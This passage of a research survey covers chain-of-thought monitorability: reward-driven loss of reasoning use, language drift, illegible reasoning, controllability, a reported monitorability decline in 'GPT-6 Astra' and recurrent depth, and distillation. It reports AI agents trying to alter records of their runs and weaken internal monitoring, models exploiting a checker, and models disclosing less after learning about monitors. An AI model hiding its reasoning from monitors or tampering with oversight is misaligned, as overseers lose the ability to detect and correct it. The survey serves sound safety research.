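A task reward can also make reasoning less informative when there is no fault to exploit. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks, including geometry and matrix manipulation, and rewarded only the final answer (*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, 2026). They measured whether the model used its reasoning and whether another model could get the answer from that reasoning.

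Their measure of use, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR), compares the model's confidence in its answer after *k* tokens of reasoning, *p*<sub>k</sub>, with its confidence after all *T* tokens:

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. A model that is already sure of its answer before it starts writing has a CIR of about zero. If a model's confidence is 10% for the first half of the reasoning and 95% from then on, its CIR is about 0.22 (using natural logarithms).

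To measure sufficiency, Yu and colleagues deleted the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to a second model, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if the second model gives the same answer both times. The test is lenient because reasoning can pass without containing every step.

CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end of training, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1. On matrix manipulation, for example, accuracy could rise while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan or a partial restatement of the instructions. On geometry, by contrast, the model increasingly wrote out the slopes and equations it needed. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

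Yu and colleagues then trained the model to answer without any reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this worked about as well as training with reasoning, or better. The model had apparently learned to do these tasks within its layers, so it no longer needed its reasoning, and the reward did nothing to preserve it.

Whether a chain of thought degrades or improves depends on the training data and the type of model. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning generally made the reasoning of models that process images and text less faithful, even on problems without misleading captions. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that RLVR can make reasoning easier to monitor, but that the gain depends strongly on the training data. It links the gain to less varied outputs and more attention to the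 prompt, not to the model relying more on its reasoning. A rise in monitorability may therefore be weak evidence that the model uses what it writes.

### Drift away from ordinary language

Reasoning can also become harder to read while the model still uses it. One model had to calculate how many friends Lily and Amy have together, if Lily has 50 and Amy has 20 more. It wrote that "Lily's total friends" came to 50 + 50 = 100, added 20, and correctly answered 120. The arithmetic is valid, but the label is wrong, so a reader who took it literally would think the model had made a mistake.

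The example comes from Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*. They define language drift as the distance between a model's text and human text, averaged over prompts. If *P* is the probability that people would write a given combination of reasoning *z* and answer *y*, and π is the model's probability, then

$$\text{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{z,y} P(z,y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{P(z,y \mid x)}{\pi(z,y \mid x)}\right]$$

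There is a proof that RLVR allows unlimited drift, whereas supervised fine-tuning does not. The proof treats an RLVR run as any series of models whose expected reward never falls. One such series begins with the starting model and gradually blends in a second model, which always gives the best answer but precedes it with whatever text people are least likely to write. The expected reward never falls, because reward depends only on the answer. The probability of every other text shrinks towards zero, so the drift grows without limit.

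Supervised fine-tuning works differently because its examples include the reasoning. If the model gave almost no probability to that reasoning, its training loss would be very large. Sullivan and Koller assume this loss never rises during fine-tuning, which keeps the model within a finite distance of the examples. The examples are a fixed distance from human language, so the model's total drift from human language is also limited.

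Neither result shows how much drift will happen in practice. The limit for supervised fine-tuning could be very high, for instance if the examples are hard to read. RLVR allows unlimited drift but may not cause any. Sullivan and Koller cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model, so they expect drift mainly on tasks that are new to the model, where it can't succeed by making more use of reasoning it already produces.

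### Does readable reasoning cost reward?

Sullivan and Koller also prove that for any limit on drift, a looser limit allows a higher expected reward. They conclude that developers can't keep reasoning monitorable at the frontier without harming performance. The theorem is correct, but this conclusion is much stronger than the proof supports.

The problem is the measure of drift, which is infinite whenever a model has no chance of writing something that people sometimes write. A model that always produced the same perfectly clear solution would therefore have infinite drift. So would a model that never gave a wrong answer, because people sometimes do. The proof relies on this second case. The policy with the highest reward never answers incorrectly, so its drift is infinite even if its reasoning reads exactly like a person's.

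Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that all of the drift in this theorem can occur in the answers, but they say it still counts. They argue that if people usually get a problem wrong, a model that writes their reasoning and then answers correctly must be using that reasoning to mean something else. That may be true of very hard problems, but on many others some people write sound reasoning and reach the right answer, and a model could do so more often.

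The theorem also doesn't establish how much a given limit would reduce reward, and Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested the trade-off. They point to some evidence from DeepSeek, whose R1-Zero model mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. A penalty for mixing languages made the text more readable but lowered performance. This shows that making reasoning more readable can reduce performance, but not that the reduction is unavoidable or large.

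### Which models drifted?

Sullivan and Koller compared RLVR with supervised training on GSM8K, using small base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and five runs of each method per model. They then cut off each trained model's reasoning at ten points and had three other models guess its final answer without seeing the question. A guess counted as correct if it matched the trained model's own answer, even if that answer was wrong.

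The table compares the best version from each run. Its last column gives the area between the two legibility curves, which is negative when RLVR reasoning was harder to follow than supervised reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy before training | After RLVR | After supervised fine-tuning | Legibility difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
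| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

The accuracy before training includes cases where the model gave the right answer but then went on to another question. Qwen could often solve the problems already, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn more, and their reasoning was harder to read. The pattern was similar when the researchers compared versions with nearly equal accuracy.

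This fits the idea that new tasks cause drift, but with three models and one dataset, other differences between the model families could also explain it. The comparison also can't show that RLVR made any model less legible. The supervised models learned from clear solutions written by people, so they may have become more legible while the RLVR models stayed much the same. Measuring each model's legibility before this training would help settle this.

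Sullivan and Koller also had models read reasoning from other runs of the same kind. Llama and Gemma models trained with RLVR followed this reasoning less well than the supervised models did, by 0.17 and 0.09 on the same scale. The runs seem to have drifted in different directions. A developer therefore can't assume that a second model with the same starting point and training data can follow the first one's reasoning.

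### Illegible reasoning in larger models

The drift in these small models was mild. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) found much more severe cases among 14 reasoning models. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then wrote coherent final answers. Claude models were notably more legible. Among models with the same kind of training, larger ones tended to be less legible, and harder questions led to less legible reasoning.

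The contrast between Claude and the other models suggests that training on outcomes doesn't inevitably make reasoning illegible. The contrast doesn't show what prevents illegibility, because developers also differ in their data, their supervised fine-tuning and whether graders read the reasoning.

When Jose cut the reasoning off at a legibility threshold, accuracy fell by 53%, so the illegible text may have helped the models reach their answers. But part of the loss could have come from having fewer steps to work with, or from removing readable steps along with the unreadable ones.

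Jose considers several explanations for the odd words. They might be a hidden code or an accidental product of training. They might also be vestigial, meaning that training made them more common because they appeared in successful answers, although they didn't help produce those answers. That would be a case of trait hitchhiking.

### Unreadable reasoning and missing information

Both kinds of decline make monitoring harder, but they are different problems:

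| | The text contains what determined the output | The text leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| A person can read it | An ordinary worked solution | Clear working on BigMath, then an answer that exploits the checker |
| A person can't read it | A private shorthand that the model still uses | Random words with no effect on the answer |

A check on legibility alone can miss a loss of information. On all three of Anwar and colleagues' tasks, reasoning trained on the faulty reward scored at least 3.97 out of 4 for legibility, but its coverage was as low as 0.98 on Lean4 and 0.81 on MBPP. The monitor still caught most of the hacking on MBPP, where coverage was lowest. A sentence can sometimes reveal a hack while explaining almost nothing about how the program works.

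A model's answer can still depend on the content of reasoning that has drifted. Sullivan and Koller replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning of similar length that it had written for another question. The probability of its original answer typically fell by about 0.6 to 0.7 in the Llama RLVR runs and 0.3 to 0.5 in the Gemma runs, so the models weren't just using the extra tokens as time to compute. This test can't show that every sentence mattered, because the replacement text usually contained a different total that the model could copy.

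Anwar and colleagues describe the difference formally. Let π be the model's actual probabilities for its output *O*, given the prompt *X* and the reasoning *Z*, and let *q* be the monitor's estimate of them. The information gap is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid X,Z)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid X,Z)\big)\big]$$

It is large when the model can predict its coming output from the reasoning but the monitor can't. A separate term, the elicitation error, covers cases where the monitor can predict the output but misjudges whether it is a hack. Together, the two terms limit how far the monitor's predictions can be from an ideal monitor's.

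If the model monitors itself, the information gap is zero, because *q* equals π. Self-monitoring could help with private shorthand, but the developer would have to rely on the suspect model to judge honestly. It wouldn't help with missing information, which even an ideal reader can't recover from the text.

### Training without rewards

Supervised fine-tuning can also remove reasoning, even though it limits drift. Many companies adapt a reasoning model to their own work by training it on pairs of questions and answers that contain no separate reasoning. The training loss is then lowest when the model skips its reasoning and answers immediately.

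In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four open reasoning models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions of this kind. They tested the models every 100 steps on chemistry, mathematics and programming, and counted reasoning as valid if it was complete, non-empty and separate from the answer. Valid reasoning could quickly become rare, even when the models still gave plausible answers.

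Accuracy alone can hide a loss of reasoning. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when it reasons and 70% when it doesn't. If the share of answers with reasoning falls from 100% to 20%, overall accuracy falls only from 90% to 74%. Someone who saw that drop might think the model had become somewhat worse at reasoning, when it had mostly stopped reasoning. Twist and colleagues therefore also report accuracy for just the answers with valid reasoning. In several settings, this accuracy stayed high while such answers became rare.

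Their chemistry answers included a short explanation, so some of the reasoning may have moved into the final answer. A person reading the whole response might miss little, but a monitor that reads only the reasoning section would have nothing to check. The collapse was much milder when the researchers excluded the missing reasoning from the training loss, so the model no longer learned to leave it out.

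Learning about monitoring could also make a model's chain of thought less informative. Haskins, Chughtai and Engels fine-tuned models on documents that described chain-of-thought monitoring, and the models then disclosed less about their behaviour in their reasoning. The change was smaller on a task where the models needed the reasoning more. The researchers think this shows that the effect is possible, but not that it occurs in today's models, because such documents would be much less concentrated in ordinary pretraining data. They also could not tell whether the models were using what they had learned about the monitor or had just learned to avoid certain subjects.

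## Are newer frontier models' chains of thought becoming less informative?

Most experiments on what makes reasoning less informative use small models and rewards designed to cause problems. Evidence about the largest commercial models comes mainly from their developers. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were fairly easy to monitor and that reinforcement learning was doing little harm to monitorability. By September 2026, it was reporting that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was markedly harder to monitor, and people inside and outside the company disagreed about the cause.

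### Longer reasoning and larger models

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which summarises the work of Guan and colleagues, covers 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. In almost every setting, a monitor that could read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only actions and outputs. But monitorability was very low on Scruples, which tests whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is trying to please the user.

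Models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. OpenAI also asked models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had meaningfully used a hint. Monitors learned more when they could read the reasoning behind the replies, not just the replies. A short chain of thought can therefore leave out information that the model could still write down if asked.

In two of OpenAI's largest training runs, monitorability rose early on and then changed little, although OpenAI had reasons to expect reinforcement learning to reduce it. These included limits on the length of chains of thought and the possibility that rewards on outputs would also affect the reasoning. OpenAI acknowledged that two runs can't rule out harm at a larger scale.

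Model size mattered more. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute differed by a factor of about 100, gave them all reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and programming tasks, and compared them at equal scores on standard tests. A smaller model that reasoned at length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. A developer who chooses the smaller model must use more computing and accept slightly lower capability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax.

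A likely explanation is that a larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so it can do more of its work without writing it down. The size of the effect is uncertain, because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one didn't fit the pattern. Still, the result was a bad sign, since developers keep spending more on pretraining.

### Poor control over reasoning text

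In the November 2025 talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, OpenAI safety researcher Korbak (2025) gave two reasons why monitoring works. Transformers have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, and models struggle to keep information out of that reasoning even when told to.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* gave evidence for the claim about control. It introduced CoT-Control, a test suite of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a question from an existing benchmark with an instruction for how to write the reasoning, such as using only lowercase, avoiding certain keywords or ending every sentence with a given word. A model's controllability is the share of its reasoning texts that follow the instruction.

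The 13 models tested scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Many wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the rule and kept breaking it, so they had understood the instruction but couldn't follow it while working on the problem.

Larger models had somewhat more control over their chains of thought, but control fell with longer reasoning and with more reinforcement learning. In a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained on mathematics, it dropped by more than a factor of ten over the training run. Developers were improving reasoning models mainly through these two methods at the time, so the outlook for monitoring seemed good. However, OpenAI said it did not know why controllability was low or whether it would stay low.

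Low scores on this test are also less reassuring than they seem, because writing 1,000 words without a capital letter takes constant attention, while leaving out one sentence about a hint does not. Models had been omitting hints from their reasoning since at least 2023.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI promised to report controllability in its system cards, the test reports it publishes when it releases a model. The GPT-6 Astra system card (2026) compares chains of thought of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens. Astra followed the instructions in 60.9% of them. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 16.1%, and GPT-5.5 Thinking managed only 1.7%.

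The comparison must match reasoning lengths because control gets harder as reasoning gets longer, and Astra writes less than earlier models did. Matching lengths may also understate the change. If Astra can do harder work in 1,000 tokens, it is controlling its text on problems where Sol would have needed to write much more.

The increase looks less sudden in odds than in percentage points. The odds that a model would follow the instruction rose about elevenfold from GPT-5.5 Thinking to Sol, and about eightfold from Sol to Astra. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but whatever made reasoning more controllable seems to have begun before Astra.

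Astra also did worse on OpenAI's standard monitorability tests, in which nobody encouraged the model to evade a monitor. A monitor that read the prompt and the reasoning, but not the model's actions, caught less of the behaviour it was meant to detect than it had with earlier models. Astra was about as easy to monitor as Sol on some tests, and the decline came mainly from others, such as those on destructive actions and health questions.

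Part of the decline comes from Astra using fewer tokens to reach an answer, which gives a monitor less to read. Its reasoning was still informative when it wrote more. The December 2025 results would predict this for a more capable model that needs less text. Brevity doesn't explain why the losses were larger on some subjects than on others, unless those subjects also need less written reasoning.

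The monitors OpenAI uses in practice read actions as well as reasoning, and OpenAI staff said these monitors still worked reliably. But OpenAI warned in the system card that similar declines in future models would soon reduce its confidence that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

### What raises no-CoT capability and controllability?

OpenAI followed this with *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), which examined pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data. The study tracked controllability and how capable models are without a chain of thought.

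They measured the quality of pretraining by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens *w*, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right)$$

A model that gave every actual next token a probability of 1/10 would have a perplexity of 10. If it raised those probabilities to 1/5, its perplexity would fall to 5.

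Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity before further training were better at reasoning without a chain of thought. A plausible reason is that people often write down a result without the working, as in "17 boxes of 24 make 408". To give "408" a high probability, a model has to do the multiplication within its layers, so pretraining rewards calculation without written steps. Pretraining also teaches a model to reason in ordinary language, so it makes the chain of thought readable as well as less necessary.

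In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the blogger draganover (2026) collected further evidence that the two are correlated, and asked all leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models, as OpenAI had done. A correlation across models doesn't establish the cause. Models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and more recent, and they may differ in depth and data, any of which could improve silent reasoning.

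Some architectural changes also improved models' ability to solve problems without a chain of thought. A deeper network can do more steps of computation before it outputs a token, so a problem that once needed written steps may no longer need them.

Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both increase controllability. Reinforcement learning had the opposite effect in Olmo 3, where controllability fell tenfold, but the two training runs had little in common. The Olmo model learned only to get mathematics right, and nothing in that task rewards control over wording. A commercial model also learns to use tools, follow detailed instructions and write messages that other people or programs will read. The effect of reinforcement learning on controllability could therefore depend on what it rewards.

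Training a new model on model-generated data, meaning text written by the developer's existing models, can raise controllability without any reward. One possible reason is that this text includes reasoning that already fits a request, which the new model imitates.

Wang and colleagues use no-CoT capability and controllability as proxies for monitorability, which they acknowledge are imperfect, and conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up. That conclusion depends on how closely the proxies track monitorability. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, and one that can follow instructions about its reasoning may never use that ability to leave anything out.

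In October 2026, *The First Few Tokens Matter* still described the link between controllability and lower monitorability as an open question. It cites work in which one kind of controllability, skill at starting sentences in a required way, predicted how much models hid after training on documents about monitoring. Another kind, skill at changing the case of letters, did not predict this. A single controllability score may therefore mix abilities that matter for monitoring with others that don't.

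A more direct test is to increase controllability on purpose. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) did this with gpt-oss-20b, an open model with about 20 billion parameters. Training the model to control its reasoning in one way also made it better at following instructions it had not practised, such as avoiding a particular word. The paper then tested whether the model left out evidence that a monitor could use, although nobody had told it to hide anything. As the title indicates, such a model can reveal less, which supports the idea that controllability can reduce monitorability. But the training also shortened the model's reasoning, and shorter reasoning tends to reveal less anyway.

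### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models from several companies before their release, so its results depend less on any one developer's account. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues predicted in *Loss of Oversight*, based on 25 expert interviews and a literature review, that the foundations of AI oversight would erode without intervention. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents the findings for a wider audience.

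*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Astra, without writing any reasoning, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. It also reports that no model AISI had previously tested could solve problems that would take such a student more than about six minutes.

The jump may be partly an artefact. AISI had limited time when it first tested Astra, for the system card, and warned that the estimate might be inflated because Astra could have seen some of the problems during training (contamination). A model can recall an answer without writing out any steps, but recall wouldn't help it with a new problem.

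AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but they still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use, without an explicit instruction.

Even an ordinary test can give misleading results if the model suspects that it is being tested. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether someone was evaluating it in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that a monitor was watching. Researchers know about these suspicions largely because the models wrote them down. If models stop doing that, researchers will find it harder to tell whether a model's behaviour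 in a test is typical.

Besides the reported decline in Astra, Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than its predecessors. However, 凤凰网 reports that when OpenAI's agents tried to alter records of their own runs and weaken internal monitoring, they said so openly in their reasoning. This is encouraging, but the sample is biased because investigators are less likely to find cases where the reasoning did not reveal the behavior.

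AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. It saw no sign that the decline would reverse without intervention.

### Why did Astra become harder to monitor?

OpenAI staff attribute the decline mainly to greater intelligence. Korbak, then at the company, wrote in September that it came from a jump in ability, not from direct pressure on the chain of thought or changes in architecture. Korbak said controllability had risen closely with capability without a chain of thought across several generations of OpenAI's models.

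In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that better pretraining has made models much smarter even when they write no reasoning, and that they are getting better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning. Both changes fit the explanation from intelligence. But he also wrote that reasoning is increasingly mixed with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise many of those interactions, which makes it harder to separate the reasoning it leaves alone from the text it grades.

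That last cause is a kind of training pressure. If training rewards a model for keeping certain details out of messages to customers, the model may start leaving them out of its reasoning too, through the parametric spillover that Drori and colleagues found in small models. Nobody has shown that this happened in Astra, but OpenAI could have caused it even while following its rule against grading the chain of thought.

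Critics argue that intelligence alone can't explain so large a drop. Based on Astra's general ability, one critic would have expected it to manage problems of about five to nine minutes without written reasoning, far below AISI's estimate. Critics also point out that reinforcement learning lowered controllability in OpenAI's March study, whereas Korbak reported that controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models. If more of the same training now has the opposite effect, something else about the training must have changed.

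They suspect several causes. The pretraining data may now contain many discussions of how AI companies monitor reasoning, and models trained on such documents disclosed less in experiments by Haskins and colleagues. OpenAI might also have accidentally put pressure on the reasoning, as Anthropic did when it exposed reasoning to graders. That exposure may also help explain why, before Astra, Claude models had more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's models did.

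The suspect that caused the most alarm was recurrent depth. The technology publication The Information reported in September that Astra used this technique, also called a looped transformer, in which the network processes the same text several times before producing a token. If a network has *L* layers and runs *m* of them *K* times, the number of layers that a token passes through is

$$D = L + (K-1)\,m$$

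A hypothetical model with 60 layers that runs 20 of them three times has an effective depth of 100 layers. It gets more steps of computation that it doesn't write out, without adding parameters.

A long calculation must still pass through the text, because the extra steps end when the model writes its next token. Some early reactions were therefore wrong to treat this technique as the end of readable reasoning. A design that carried vectors instead of words from one token to the next would be more worrying, because it could let a model reason at any length without putting that reasoning into words. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, thought that Astra still relied on written reasoning, but feared that OpenAI would extend the technique until little of the reasoning was in words.

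Pachocki replied that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and warned that confused reporting could set off a race toward models that can't be monitored. Pachocki and his co-authors had asked developers in a 2025 position paper to measure and report monitorability (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*).

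A factor of two is more reassuring for some tasks than for others. Doubling the depth roughly doubles the number of steps a model can do silently when each step needs the result of the one before, but the gain could be much greater when parts of the work can be done in parallel. In the cup problem, ten rounds handle 1,000 moves, and twenty would in principle handle about a million, though the network would probably reach other limits first.

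OpenAI says that recurrent depth had a small effect on Astra's monitorability. Its own lifecycle study found that some architectural changes increase a model's capability without a chain of thought, and draganover argues that looping can raise this capability beyond the level expected from perplexity alone. These positions are compatible if Astra loops only a little. Recurrent depth is a less convincing explanation for controllability, which had already risen steeply between GPT-5.5 Thinking and Sol.

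Outsiders can't settle this question. OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version of Astra with its reasoning switched off, so outsiders can't repeat the test of what Astra can do without a chain of thought. They also can't compare Astra with a version trained without loops.

### Training, architecture and ability

Astra weakens the claim that training alone determines faithfulness, because architecture may matter too. A model's depth limits how much it can compute before it has to write out its reasoning, and developers can now add depth by looping existing layers. If two models had the same data and rewards but only one looped its layers, that model could need less written reasoning on the same problem.

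Training still matters, even when developers don't reward or penalize the chain of thought. Better pretraining can make the reasoning less necessary, and reinforcement learning on other tasks can make it more controllable. The effect of model size is hard to attribute to either training or architecture. In OpenAI's December 2025 experiment, the larger models had more layers, wider layers and more pretraining compute, so the experiment can't show which of these made them harder to monitor.

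If intelligence is the main cause, models of similar capability from other companies should show a similar decline even without recurrent depth, and the decline will be hard to reverse without giving up capability. If the main cause is instead recurrent depth, data about monitoring or misplaced grading, removing it should restore much of the monitorability at the same level of capability. OpenAI could test this by training copies of one base model with and without each of these three factors, then comparing how much their reasoning reveals when they are equally good at the task.

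## Does distillation pass on an explanation's reliability?

Suppose a large model's chain of thought has passed every available test of faithfulness, and its developer uses the model as a teacher for a smaller one. The student's chain of thought will probably look much like the teacher's. But the student may reach its answers differently, and most forms of distillation would not reveal this.

### What each form of distillation copies

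Let *x* be a question, *r* the teacher's reasoning and *a* its answer. The student assigns probabilities π<sub>S</sub> and attention weights *a*<sup>S</sup>, and the teacher assigns π<sub>T</sub> and *a*<sup>T</sup>. Training lowers one of these losses:

| What the student copies | Loss on one example |
|---|---|
| Answers | $-\log \pi_S(a \mid x)$ |
| Reasoning text and answers | $-\log \pi_S(r \mid x) - \log \pi_S(a \mid x, r)$ |
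| Output probabilities | $\sum_n \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n}) \,\Vert\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n})\big)$ |
| Attention maps | $-\sum_{i,j} a^T_{ij} \log a^S_{ij}$, added to the loss for the task |

Training on answers alone can change the student's reasoning only as a side effect. Training the student to copy the teacher's reasoning text directly pushes its chain of thought to resemble that text, because the loss depends on every word of the reasoning.

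*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) describes the most common method for copying reasoning from one model to another. The teacher model writes out a solution to each problem, and the developer discards the solutions with wrong answers and trains the student model to produce the rest. Developers use this method because commercial models' output probabilities are often private and because two models may divide text into different tokens.

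Output probabilities contain more information, since they also show which other words the teacher assigned high probability. The table gives the on-policy version, in which the student writes the text *y* and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next token. Even this doesn't guarantee that the student will closely match the teacher. In experiments on image classifiers, *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found that students could make very different predictions from their teachers, even when the students had the capacity to match them perfectly.

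### Learning the text and the answer separately

A bakery fills 7 bags with 6 rolls each, then sells 5 rolls. The teacher writes "7 × 6 = 42, and 42 − 5 = 37" and answers 37. Two students learn from this example and many like it. Student A takes its answer from the last number in its reasoning. Student B gets the answer straight from the question, within its layers, and has learned to write out the calculation as a separate skill. If both give the reasoning a probability of 0.5 and the answer a probability of 0.9, they have the same loss:

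$$-\ln 0.5 - \ln 0.9 \approx 0.80$$

Training therefore doesn't favour either student. The difference appears only if someone changes the reasoning to "7 × 6 = 48, and 48 − 5 = 43". Student A then answers 43, while student B still answers 37. Student B's usual working is correct and easy to read, but its answer doesn't depend on that working.

*SCOTT* (2023) described this shortcut from question to answer and proposed training the student on the missing cases, so that it learns to give a different answer when the reasoning leads to one. On-policy distillation might supply a few such cases by accident. For example, if student B wrote 48 by mistake and the teacher then favoured 43, answering 37 would increase student B's loss.

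Small models can learn text and answers separately, up to a point. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained models of 124 million parameters on artificial arithmetic problems whose solutions a program can check step by step. The training data paired correct answers with reasoning from unrelated problems. The models never wrote a valid solution, yet they answered 82% of new problems correctly. They solved nearly all problems with up to four operations but only 20% of those with fifteen, slightly better than the roughly 15% they would have scored by always answering zero. A model trained on the proper reasoning got 98.8% of the fifteen-operation problems right. A student can apparently do without its written steps on short problems but not on long ones, as the necessity argument predicts.

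A program rather than a teacher model wrote that reasoning. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) also used reasoning written by a program in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, where they taught small models to answer questions from a passage. On questions about events that overlap in time, Qwen3-1.7B scored 63.9% after learning from deliberately wrong reasoning with right answers, 52.9% after learning from correct reasoning, and 60.3% with no reasoning. On another dataset, correct reasoning gave the better result. In the models trained on wrong reasoning, a statistical test found no link between correct reasoning and correct answers, so Bhambri and colleagues concluded that the two were independent. That conclusion is too strong because a test can miss a weak link, but the answers clearly didn't require the stated reasons.

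Discarding solutions with wrong answers doesn't solve the problem either, because a teacher that already knows the answer can write a justification for it. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared students whose teachers saw the answer first with students whose teachers didn't. When the teacher saw the answer, the student scored 16.2 percentage points lower on a mathematics test. Most of the harm came from solutions that stated the known answer early instead of deriving it.

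### Reasoning before and after training

In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024), Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical, common-sense and mathematical questions. They then measured the faithfulness of the models' reasoning with versions of Lanham and colleagues' early-answering, filler-token and paraphrasing tests. Faithfulness fell on average, and smaller models were more at risk. But most of the training examples contained no reasoning, and the answers came from existing datasets, so the result applies mainly to student models that copy answers.

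In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) directly compared three of the forms of training. Their student model, Qwen3-4B, answered questions about scientific papers. For each question, they also made a copy of the paper with one fact changed so that the answer was different. A model that relies on the paper should change its answer too.

| Training | Correct on original paper | Correct on edited paper | Kept the old answer |
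|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% |
| Answers only | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% |
| Reasoning text | 51.4% | 42.3% | 29.6% |
| On-policy output probabilities | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% |

The last column counts only questions that the model got right on the original paper, so each row covers a slightly different set. Even so, each increase in ordinary accuracy came with less attention to the evidence. The share of relevant claims that the paper supported also fell, from 69.8% before training to 57.0% after on-policy distillation.

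The cause resembles the difference between students A and B. During training, the paper and the student's own prior belief often pointed to the same answer, so relying on either worked equally well. Distillation made the student keep the original answer about 5 percentage points more often in the quarter of questions where its prior preference for that answer was weakest, and about 20 points more often in the quarter where it was strongest.

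This loss can be avoided. When Xu and colleagues showed the teacher the exact passage that determined the answer, the student kept the old answer only 14.8% of the time, less often than before any distillation. Its accuracy on the original papers also rose to 60.6%. Training on pairs of papers with different answers helped too, though the student still kept the old answer 25.9% of the time.

A student's reasoning can also become less accurate as its answers improve. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B on a DeepSeek model's solutions to medical exam questions. The student's accuracy, measured by its most common answer across 64 attempts, rose from 74.7% to 84.1%. But the share of its reasoning steps that a judge model marked as factually wrong rose from 30.6% to 50.3%, compared with 17.3% for the teacher. Two clinicians who checked 450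 steps, without knowing which model wrote them, found smaller increases of about 13 percentage points. In one case the student chose the right option but confused an impaired ability to dilute urine with an impaired ability to concentrate it.

Errors increased even in reasoning that led to correct answers, so checking the answers wouldn't have revealed the problem. Larger Qwen students showed smaller increases, and the reasoning of Mistral 7B, a much weaker model, improved. Jiang and colleagues measured whether the steps were true, not whether the student used them, and a student that reasons incorrectly can still report its reasoning accurately.

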